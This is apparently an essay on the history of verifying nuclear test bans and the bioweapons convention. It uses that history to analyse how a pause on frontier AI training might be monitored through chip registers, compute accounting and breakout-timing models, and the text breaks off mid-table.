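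On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. President Eisenhower dismissed this as a gimmick but proposed a meeting of technical experts, which opened in Geneva on 1 July. The Americans expected the experts to find out whether anyone could police a ban. The Soviet government regarded the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty and sent a senior diplomat along with its scientists.

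The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the ocean, which give off sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. A deeply buried test gives off only seismic waves, and the experts had records from just one contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT) in Nevada in September 1957. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves as strong as Rainier's, so a monitoring network had to detect explosions and distinguish them from earthquakes.

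The only method they accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes was *first motion*. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, it should first move down at some stations.

The number of stations needed depended on the smallest explosion they had to detect. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 stations on land and ten on ships, which he believed would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that the stations could not identify. The Soviet side estimated that there would be 20 such events a year, and the Americans estimated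 100.

Both sides accepted a version of Penney's plan. Physics Today quotes the experts as declaring it "technically feasible" to build "a workable and effective control system". The experts did not settle who could order an inspection. Western delegates wanted an inspection for every suspicious event, while the Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

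The five-kiloton level was a compromise between delegations. Nobody had established that secret tests below that level would be harmless or that tests above it would be dangerous. Richards and Zavales think test-ban debates have been confused ever since because governments ask technical experts whether a detection system is good enough, which is a political question.

Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October 1958, when formal negotiations were due to begin, and to extend the pause if the parties installed a control system and made progress on other arms control. All three nuclear powers rushed through as many tests as they could before the talks. The Soviet Union ran a few more in early November before all three stopped. They never built the control posts, so during the moratorium each government had to rely on its own instruments and spies.

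### The dispute over small explosions

In January 1959 the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the experts had been too optimistic. The United States had set off eight underground explosions in Nevada the previous October, in the Hardtack II series. Only two produced seismic data good enough for judging the Geneva network, but American seismologists used that data to lower their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to about 4.06.

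Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, this modest correction suggested that 10 to 15 times as many earthquakes as expected would resemble an explosion of a given size. Penney's network would then reach 90 per cent identification only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

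Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised another difficulty, *decoupling*. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock flexes without breaking, which Latter calculated might make the seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. A panel of White House advisers was looking for ways to strengthen the network without adding more manned posts, and its early work appears in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. The panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that was serious about an agreement would spend money finding ways to cheat.

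The Soviet scientists at first refused to consider the Hardtack data, on the grounds that the Americans had used a different model of seismometer from the one the experts had specified. They later made a better criticism, which concerned the "shadow zone" between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, where seismic waves are weak because a layer deep in the earth bends them away. The Soviet scientists wanted to leave out readings from this zone, while the Americans wanted to average all the readings. Including the shadow zone lowered the magnitude calculated for each explosion and made the network look worse. Each side preferred the treatment of the data that supported its own position, and in late 1959 their working group broke up without a joint statement.

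Romney's estimates were badly wrong. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that about zero Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year were indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. He had also overestimated how many earthquakes happen and how strong they must be for a network to detect them. He had very little data, so the errors are not evidence of bad faith, but they made a ban look much harder to verify than it was.

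Decoupling was a real effect, but using it was difficult. In 1962 American engineers estimated that a cavity for a 100-ton explosion would take a year to build and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it, although they had no need to keep it secret.

### The magnitude 4.75 proposal

In *The President's News Conference* of 11 February 1960, Eisenhower (1960) announced a way around the dispute. The parties would permanently ban every kind of nuclear test they could already monitor, then extend the ban as detection improved. For underground tests, the American negotiators proposed banning those above seismic magnitude 4.75.

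A limit in magnitudes is more practical than one in kilotons because seismologists calculate magnitude directly from the size of the waves, but need a further formula to convert it into yield. American instructions to the delegation, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, also provided for lowering the threshold as measuring equipment improved or the Soviet Union accepted more inspections. A compute cap, by contrast, has to fall because the technology it limits keeps improving.

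The proposal left smaller tests legal. On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the 4.75 threshold and a joint research programme, but insisted on a moratorium on tests below the threshold and did not accept the American quota of about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory. *Draft Paper with Eisenhower's Revisions* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1960) contains a draft of the American reply. Each government would declare that it would refrain from smaller tests for an agreed period, as long as the joint research was actively under way and there was no sign that the others were testing. Eisenhower would not commit himself beyond 20 January 1961, when his term ended.

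This combination is a good model for a pause on something only partly measurable. The parties would have banned what they could check and paused the rest while they learned to check it. The pause also depended on whether they were doing the research, which is much easier to observe than whether it had succeeded.

In a presentation that Herter passed on to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission in *Letter From Herter to McCone*, Eisenhower's science advisers warned that after two years there would still be a yield below which nobody could tell explosions from earthquakes. The government would then face "a purely political decision" about whether to accept the risk of cheating, ask for more controls or resume small tests. Better measurements would only make that decision better informed.

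The research was also hard to separate from the nuclear testing it was supposed to help stop. To study detection properly, the Americans wanted to set off nuclear explosions underground, and the Soviet government suspected that they would use these to develop weapons. It had some reason for suspicion, since the Pentagon planned to put weapons-effects experiments beside some of the research explosions. The advisers suggested using obsolete American bombs and letting Soviet scientists inspect them first, but the two sides could not agree on safeguards.

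In May 1960 a summit in Paris collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. By June, Moscow had disowned its own scientists' statements about taking part in coordinated research, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* in Foreign Relations of the United States. The American promise to pause small tests depended on that research.

The 4.75 limit would also have restricted the two countries much less equally than it seemed to. In 1960 American experts thought it corresponded to about 19 or 20 kilotons. Later measurements put it at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, which the Soviet Union had not yet used for underground tests. An early hint of the difference came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported that it shook the ground like a five-kiloton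 explosion in Nevada. Latter said he did not accept the claim because the engineers had given no details to confirm it.

### How the moratorium ended

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, blaming French tests and the crisis over Berlin. It tested openly, in the atmosphere. The series had obviously taken a long time to prepare, and it included the largest bomb ever exploded, at roughly 50 megatons. The American laboratories were not ready. During the moratorium, their government had not even let them buy cable, in case this looked like preparation to resume testing.

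A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe later concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research for the series during the moratorium. The negotiators had spent nearly three years arguing about small secret tests, and nobody has shown that any took place. They had paid much less attention to preparations for large open tests, which ended the pause. Even a perfect measure of whether an activity has stopped gives no warning that it is about to restart. In 1962 the United States proposed that heads of state periodically declare that no preparations were under way, and that each side inspect the other's declared test sites. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

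### The treaty of 1963

The two sides slowly moved closer on inspections. The United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory to between 8 and 10, partly because better data showed there would be only 10 to 15 unidentified events there above magnitude 4.75. Khrushchev offered two or three. Both sides liked the idea of sealed automatic seismometers, or "black boxes", but the Americans thought they needed at least seven in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government would accept only three.

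Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and opponents there were attacking any ban that relied on so few checks. In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and finished a treaty banning the rest in ten days. It has five short articles and does not provide for inspectors. Each country would watch the others with *national technical means*, the instruments it could operate without their cooperation.

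The Limited Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. Its negotiators had banned the tests that were easy to check, so the nuclear powers moved their testing underground, where it was hardest to check. The American military chiefs had supported the treaty on condition that the United States keep up an extensive underground programme. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

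Seismologists solved most of the underground problem a few years later. They found that when an earthquake and an explosion produce equal *body waves*, which travel through the deep earth, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. By the late 1960s their methods met the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Much of the progress came from studying underground tests. As with recombinant DNA, the activity that followed the pause gave researchers the evidence they had lacked during it.

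### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Neither country was giving up much. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, writes that missiles carrying several warheads had greatly reduced the need for very powerful tests, and that both governments wanted an agreement to strengthen détente. The American delegation expected a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, large tests in Nevada were already shaking buildings in Las Vegas.

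This time the parties set the limit in kilotons, so each needed a formula to convert the other's seismic magnitudes into yields. The published formulas for the two main sites, with *m* for magnitude and *Y* for yield in kilotons, are

Soviet site: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y.

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would be legal. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the test's magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to this reading would calculate that log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67, which makes Y about 470 kilotons. The Soviet Union would appear to have tested a bomb about three times the legal limit.

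| Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula | Yield by the Soviet-site formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | 10.6 kilotons | 2.5 kilotons |
| 5.68 | 150 kilotons | 44 kilotons |
| 6.08 | about 470 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

The rock beneath the Kazakh site carries body waves efficiently, while the hotter rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of their energy. American analysts had known that geology mattered since December 1961, when a three-kiloton explosion in New Mexico produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton one had in Nevada. They corrected the Nevada formula before applying it to Soviet tests, so 470 kilotons was never an official estimate. But they disagreed about how large the correction should be, and too small a correction still made legal tests look illegal.

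The treaty's remedy was for the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, so that each could calibrate its formula for the other's sites. But they would do this only when they ratified the treaty. The Reagan administration declined to ratify because of concerns about verification, and from 1984 it accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The dispute therefore prevented the exchange of information that could have settled it.

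*Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that the accusations were wrong and resulted from failing to account properly for the differences between the sites. The rock beneath the sites distorts surface waves much less than body waves, so seismologists used surface waves to calibrate the body-wave readings. They found that the seven largest Soviet tests up to 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kilotons. A country that was ignoring the limit would probably not have clustered its largest tests so close to it. In 1986 the CIA revised its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields.

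Even the right formula leaves some error. With the Soviet-site formula, a reading that is 0.1 too high makes a 150-kiloton test look like one of about 204 kilotons. A country that tests right at the limit will seem to exceed it about half the time, so a single reading above 150 proves little. Somebody has to decide how far and how often readings must exceed the limit to count as a violation. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, explained that calling a treaty "verifiable" always involves a political judgement about the treaty's benefits as well as the risk of cheating. Someone who thinks a treaty is worth little will want near-perfect monitoring before accepting it.

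### The Joint Verification Experiment

The American government wanted to measure large Soviet tests at the test site, using a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and electronics on the surface record how fast it gets shorter. A more powerful explosion crushes it faster. Since the cable is only metres from the bomb, the geology between Kazakhstan and a distant seismometer doesn't affect the measurement. But the other side's engineers have to come to the site before the explosion.

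In 1986 the United States invited Soviet scientists to inspect the equipment in Nevada and use it during an American test, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet officials preferred seismic methods. The two governments made progress on the dispute when they sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva in 1987. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes how these specialists and the diplomats decided to compare the methods on real explosions instead of arguing about which was better.

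They measured one test in Nevada in August 1988 and one at the Soviet site that September. Each team brought its own equipment to both tests, so it could compare its readings with the other's. The Soviet side also disclosed the yields of earlier tests. Ringdal (1989) checked these against recordings from Norway, thousands of kilometres away, and found that one type of seismic wave could potentially give very accurate yield estimates.

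The two countries then wrote a new verification protocol, which allowed on-site measurement of the larger tests, and the treaty took effect on 11 December 1990. The experiment had led to an agreement that the two countries had failed to reach in sixteen years of arguing about formulas. But the treaty came too late to restrict Soviet testing, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October.

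It worked partly because a yield is a physical quantity that does not depend on who measures it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) says that nuclear verification generally rests on measurements that experts can check independently against objective standards, and that AI has no similar method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. The lack of such a method is a serious obstacle to verifying that a model is safe, but less of an obstacle to counting the chips used to train it.

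### The comprehensive test ban's network

The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has still not entered into force, could draw on much more monitoring work in 1994 than Penney could in 1958. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva had set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. The group designed a system for exchanging seismic data and ran large trials in 1984 and 1991. A third trial began in January 1995, while diplomats were still drafting the treaty. Governments could therefore debate a network that was already producing data.

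The treaty's monitoring system has 170 seismic stations, of which 50 send data continuously and the others on request. Other stations detect underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. If the treaty were in force, a member could also ask for an on-site inspection, which would need 30 votes on a 51-member council. That rule is a compromise between the automatic inspections the West wanted in 1958 and the veto the Soviet Union wanted.

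In the early 2000s Richards and Zavales expected the fifty main stations to detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. The two formulas above convert this to about 25 tons of TNT at the old Soviet site and 150 tons in Nevada. These figures are rough because researchers fitted the formulas to much larger explosions. The figures also apply only if nobody is trying to hide the test. In 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which was smaller than one kiloton, and two weeks later a station in Canada picked up radioactive xenon from it.

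The argument over small tests continues, now about yields far below those of 1959. The treaty bans any nuclear explosion but doesn't define one. The United States interprets the ban as forbidding any self-sustaining chain reaction, however brief. An experiment inside a steel vessel could break that rule while releasing less energy than a few kilograms of TNT, and seismometers abroad would not detect it. The radiation detectors that Hruby suggested in 2023 would help only if governments let rivals bring them to their test sites.

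Decoupling also came up again in February 2026, when American officials said that China had used it to conceal a nuclear test in June 2020. The treaty's organisation replied that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test, but that they were too weak for it to determine their cause from its data. China denied the accusation. An on-site inspection might help in a case like this, but nobody can request one until the treaty takes effect.

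How much this matters depends on what a country could learn from such a small test. Some weapons scientists think an experienced nuclear power could gain useful information, while others think it would add little to what that country already knows. Seismologists can lower the detection threshold further, but as Eisenhower's advisers predicted, there will always be some threshold for governments to argue about.

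### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It sets no detection level that members could dispute, and its wording covers even weapons that nobody had invented in 1972. But a laboratory growing anthrax to test a vaccine may look the same as one growing it for a weapon, and the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

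The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but some independent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody outside the country could test it.

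The outside world learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to reciprocal visits. These lapsed within a few years, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories. The Soviet Union had broken the convention for more than fifteen years, and no other member had been able to prove it.

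From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept routine visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text, saying it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and companies' commercial secrets at risk. That September journalists revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study defences against it. The government considered the project legal, but an inspector who found the model would have had to judge what it was for.

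Negotiations on a binding protocol have not resumed since. In 2022 the members created a working group on strengthening the convention, whose topics included verification. A package of proposals failed to win consensus in December 2024. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. The working group had aimed to finish by the end of 2025, but in 2026 the convention still had neither inspectors nor an agreed method of verification.

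### How much an inspection can reveal

Fear of cheating seems an obvious reason for these failures. A government can remove that fear by letting its rival carry out inspections, but few do. To explain why, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that, for an agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating likely to fail, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. No agreement is possible if the only inspections good enough to satisfy one side are too dangerous for the other.

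Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. With no inspections, and leaving out a discount for delay, an agreement can hold if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt. G is what a cheater gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and it is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. The left side of the inequality is the reward a cheater should expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

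Suppose λ is 0.1 and, in any common unit, G is 100, k is 2 and S is 30. The temptation is 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8. If the rival has a 10 per cent chance of detecting an attempt, the expected loss is 0.19 × 30 = 5.7, so cheating is worthwhile. At 30 per cent, the expected loss is 0.37 × 30 = 11.1, so the agreement holds. The break-even chance of detection is just under 19 per cent. Inspections can raise the chance of detection above that level, but they also change what each side expects from a war. If they expose the inspected state too much, its rival may do better by breaking the agreement and attacking.

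Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They believe that Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had no banned weapons left to hide, because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. They suggest that the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful because spies could count battleships under construction, so no country had to admit inspectors.

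The test-ban talks partly fit this account. Soviet negotiators consistently objected to inspections as espionage, and the 1963 treaty covered only tests that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. But it is hard to believe that eight or ten visits a year to the sites of suspected earthquakes would have endangered the Soviet Union when two or three would not. The Americans also wanted more inspections than they needed because they overestimated the number of suspicious earthquakes. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opponents block agreements mainly because the trade-off rules out the monitoring that would satisfy them. Better seismology alone would have satisfied some of the test ban's domestic opponents.

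The 1988 experiment fits better, because a CORRTEX cable measures little besides yield, and engineers developed devices to block signals that might have revealed the bomb's design. That made the monitoring more accurate without exposing much more. Politics probably also helped. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about domestic political change can lead states to risk an agreement with intensive verification even though they expect deception. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 created that kind of uncertainty.

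The American government's objections to the biological protocol match the trade-off almost exactly. It complained that inspections would reveal too little about cheats and too much about everyone else. Russia's closed military laboratories also fit it. But biology has a further difficulty that has little to do with secrecy, because someone can clean a fermenter in a few hours and go back to making vaccine. If even unrestricted inspections had only a 10 per cent chance of catching a cheat, the agreement in the example above would fail even though nobody had anything to lose by letting inspectors in.

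*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) separates these two problems. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, which determines how intrusive monitoring has to be. The second is how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy, which determines how much that monitoring reveals about them. An underground nuclear explosion is easy to distinguish from ordinary industry, and it happens at a remote site that governments can prepare for visitors. Germs are in every hospital and drug company, and nobody has yet found an instrument for checking fermenters that compares with the cable buried near a nuclear test to measure its yield.

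## Checking a pause on frontier AI and how long it can hold

Like a fermenter, an AI data centre can quickly switch between permitted and forbidden work. But advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories and cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a large training run needs thousands of them. If the United States and China paused large-scale training, their inspectors could at least count the chips.

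*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for one government to check another's AI development, including the size of its training runs. Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator would have a government's resources and might spend billions, so they want checks that would make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. In 2024, most of the methods needed years of further work.

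### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips, and in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three of them make nearly all AI processors. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip's serial number and track the chip to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that the Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible for now.

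Governments would have to find the older chips through company declarations, sales records and intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular buildings. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with legal powers could do better. They would have to do much better, because a register that omitted one chip in a thousand would leave out about 20,000, enough for two clusters of 10,000 chips.

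Without anyone's permission, satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. They may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment helps distinguish data centres from warehouses, but it doesn't show whether the computers inside are running AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests also asking the companies that supply data centres with other specialised parts, and checking declared sites for hidden rooms.

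Inspectors can start with a register, a count and cameras. A more advanced option is to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers signals from several servers. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable government.

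### Checking what known chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether anyone is using them for a large training run. This is difficult because training a model and *inference* (running a finished model) use the same basic arithmetic. The table compares the main methods in Scher and Thiergart's survey, with their estimated development times.

| Method | What it shows | Time to develop | Access it needs | What it misses |
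|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register and physical count | Where the declared chips are | Under 1 year | Entry to data centres | Undeclared chips |
| Cameras and monitored gates | Whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips | Under 2 years for gates | Continuous monitoring on site | Other sites |
| Factory inspection and custody records | Where new chips go | No new technology | Entry to factories and shipping records | Chips already sold |
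| Satellite images | Large new data centres | Under 1 year | None | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years | A network connection | Chips that are offline or have a stolen key |
| Switching off the power | That the chips are idle | Under 1 year | A view of all power supplies | Other sites |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily train together | Under 1 year | Entry and cameras, but no code | New methods of training over slow links |
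| Re-running declared work | That a logged job really happened | 1–5 years | Code and data, in a place both sides trust | Work missing from the log |
| Power and network patterns | That chips are still doing approved work | Under 2 years | Brief access to code | Carefully disguised work |
| Secure processor beside each chip | That the chip obeys set rules | 2–5 years | Physical access to fit it | Chips without one, and hidden flaws |
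| Chips built only for inference | That they are poor at training | 1–4 years | Checks on the design | Ordinary chips already in use |

Slow links between groups of chips look the most promising if governments need a method soon. In a large training run, thousands of chips process different pieces of data and constantly send one another large updates, while chips answering users' questions in text need to send very little. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 but restrict traffic between groups. Each group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. The limits might prevent some legitimate work, such as generating video, and they would stop working if researchers learned to train large models over slow connections.

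Repeating parts of a training run gives much more detailed evidence. The developer keeps a log of each run, including its data, its settings and saved copies of the model at several stages. A separate data centre repeats small segments and compares the results. If they match, the logged run probably happened as described. But both governments would have to trust that data centre with code they might guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between verification and secrecy in arms control.

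Checking power and network patterns requires less access. An inspector reads the code once, confirms that the chips are running an approved model, and records the pattern. Inspectors ask to see the code again only if the pattern changes.

For the longer term, Scher and Thiergart like the idea of sealing a small secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could record the chip's work or refuse forbidden jobs. Each government would have to believe that the other had not built in a secret way around it. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that engineers have hardly examined the hardware controls that policy proposals rely on.

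Inspectors can combine these methods in what Scher and Thiergart call *compute accounting*. Suppose a data centre could perform 5×10²⁴ operations in a month, and inspectors confirm that 4.2×10²⁴ went on permitted work. The remaining 8×10²³ is too little for a training run at the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴. But two data centres with the same remainder could exceed the cap together, so inspectors must add up the remainders across all data centres. The records are also inexact. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run declared as 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5×10²⁵, a difference of five times the cap.

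### Checking research and researchers

MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, and researchers don't need many chips to find them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in two leading models each took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

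Scher lists 28 possible measures, which the table groups by the evidence they provide. Scher doesn't grade them individually, so the table's entries on readiness and intrusiveness are approximate.

| Measures | What they show | Readiness | Intrusiveness | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards and asylum | Secret projects, from the inside | Ready | Low | Small or very loyal teams |
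| Intelligence on known suspects, and searches for unknown ones | Hiring, chip rentals, communications | Ready | High for those watched | Projects with few people and chips |
| Interviews and lie detectors | Suspicious or inconsistent accounts | Interviews are ready, but lie detectors are unreliable | Moderate to high | Good liars, and people nobody thinks to ask |
| International search warrants | Files, computers and hidden equipment | Need new legal powers | High | Places nobody suspects |
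| Sting operations | People willing to join or supply a secret project | Familiar to police | High | Anyone who doesn't take the bait |
| Resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, secure workplaces | Daily work at declared companies | Mostly familiar methods | High | Work done elsewhere |
| Automated review of company code | Experiments that break the rules | Needs adapted tools | Moderate | Code withheld from the reviewer, or code that fools it |
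| Registered research plans, review before publication, stored records, signed statements from staff | Whether accounts of the work agree | Mostly ready | Low to moderate | Determined liars |
| Checks on chip-design software and chip factories | Forbidden improvements in chips | Need a few companies to cooperate | Moderate | Better algorithms |
| Tests for unexplained gains in AI models | Signs of hidden progress | Tests are weak | Moderate | Models that nobody submits |
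| Review of training code and training data | New methods in use on monitored chips | Data checks need research | High, unless automated | Training on hidden chips |
| Monitoring of inference, checks for forbidden experiments, lists of approved models | Whether known chips are helping with forbidden research | Need much more research | High, unless automated | Hidden chips and disguised requests |

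The remaining five measures are preventive. World leaders would publicly condemn secret projects, and companies would teach researchers the rules. Governments would try to stop anyone from building AI that can do AI research, keep such models from spreading, and protect existing algorithms and data from theft.

Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the best ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared companies, Scher favours automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do, because software can report a possible breach without showing inspectors everything else.

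Reviewing the code used for large training runs could also catch discoveries from undetected research. A secret team might develop a better training method on a few chips and then want to use it on a large cluster. If all large clusters are under inspection, a reviewer might notice the unfamiliar method.

Probably no more than tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so for now inspectors could talk to many of them. Scher expects a ban to cut effort on this research to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, though this is a guess. A ban would become harder to enforce as AI takes over the research, because a secret project would then need chips but few human experts, leaving fewer people to interview or to report it. Scher also warns that governments could use many of these powers for political repression.

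### How much detection is enough

Inspectors can't catch every violation, but they may be able to make a breakout a bad bet. A country will comply if

p × L > G.

Here p is the chance that the other side discovers the breakout in time to respond. G is how much better off the country would be after a successful breakout than under the pause. L is how much a timely response would subtract from that gain.

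*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses invented values to show when a country would gain by breaking out of a pause. Complying is worth 2.5 to the country, a successful breakout 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A successful breakout therefore gains it 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 over complying. If the other side discovers the breakout in time and restarts its own programme, the country ends up in a race, which is worth 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2 less than a successful breakout. With a 20 per cent chance of timely discovery, the expected loss is 0.44, which is less than the 0.7 gain, so the breakout is worthwhile. At 40 per cent, the expected loss is 0.88, so it isn't. The break-even chance is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

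A country must also be willing to respond if the other breaks the pause. In Gan's example it is, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and staying paused while the other country advances is worth only 0.6.

A 32 per cent chance of discovery sounds achievable, but a government that tried a breakout anyway would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. It might try because it misjudged the odds or valued winning more than its rival supposed. To cut that chance of success to 10 per cent, the parties would need about six times as much monitoring in Gan's model.

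### Why the response window shrinks

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built the model to examine a scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier AI for five years. The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model has a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, and then the follower secretly restarts.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which account for 81 per cent of its progress at first. These ideas close about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so they contribute less as the gap narrows, and the follower has to finish mostly through its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, although it started only six months behind.

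The leader's *response window* is that catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. In the main example, the leader can restart at once, so the window is initially 12 months.

The window shrinks because both countries keep building data centres to serve customers during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. After two years, each country has 16 times as much computing power and can do research four times as fast. The follower is still just as far behind, but if it breaks out then, it catches up in 5.74 months.

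Monitoring therefore has to detect a breakout faster as the pause goes on. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a breakout would be in time if it began at the start of the pause. If it began in month 12, they would be too late, because the follower would catch up in 8.61 months.

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of discoveries it would produce per month during a breakout. The chance of at least one discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. The chance reaches the required 32 per cent when *m* × *w* is 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

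Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Since the pause is worth 2.5 and a race is worth 1.0, neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5. The most monitoring they will accept is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556, and the shortest workable window, which Gan calls the *critical window*, is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
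|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
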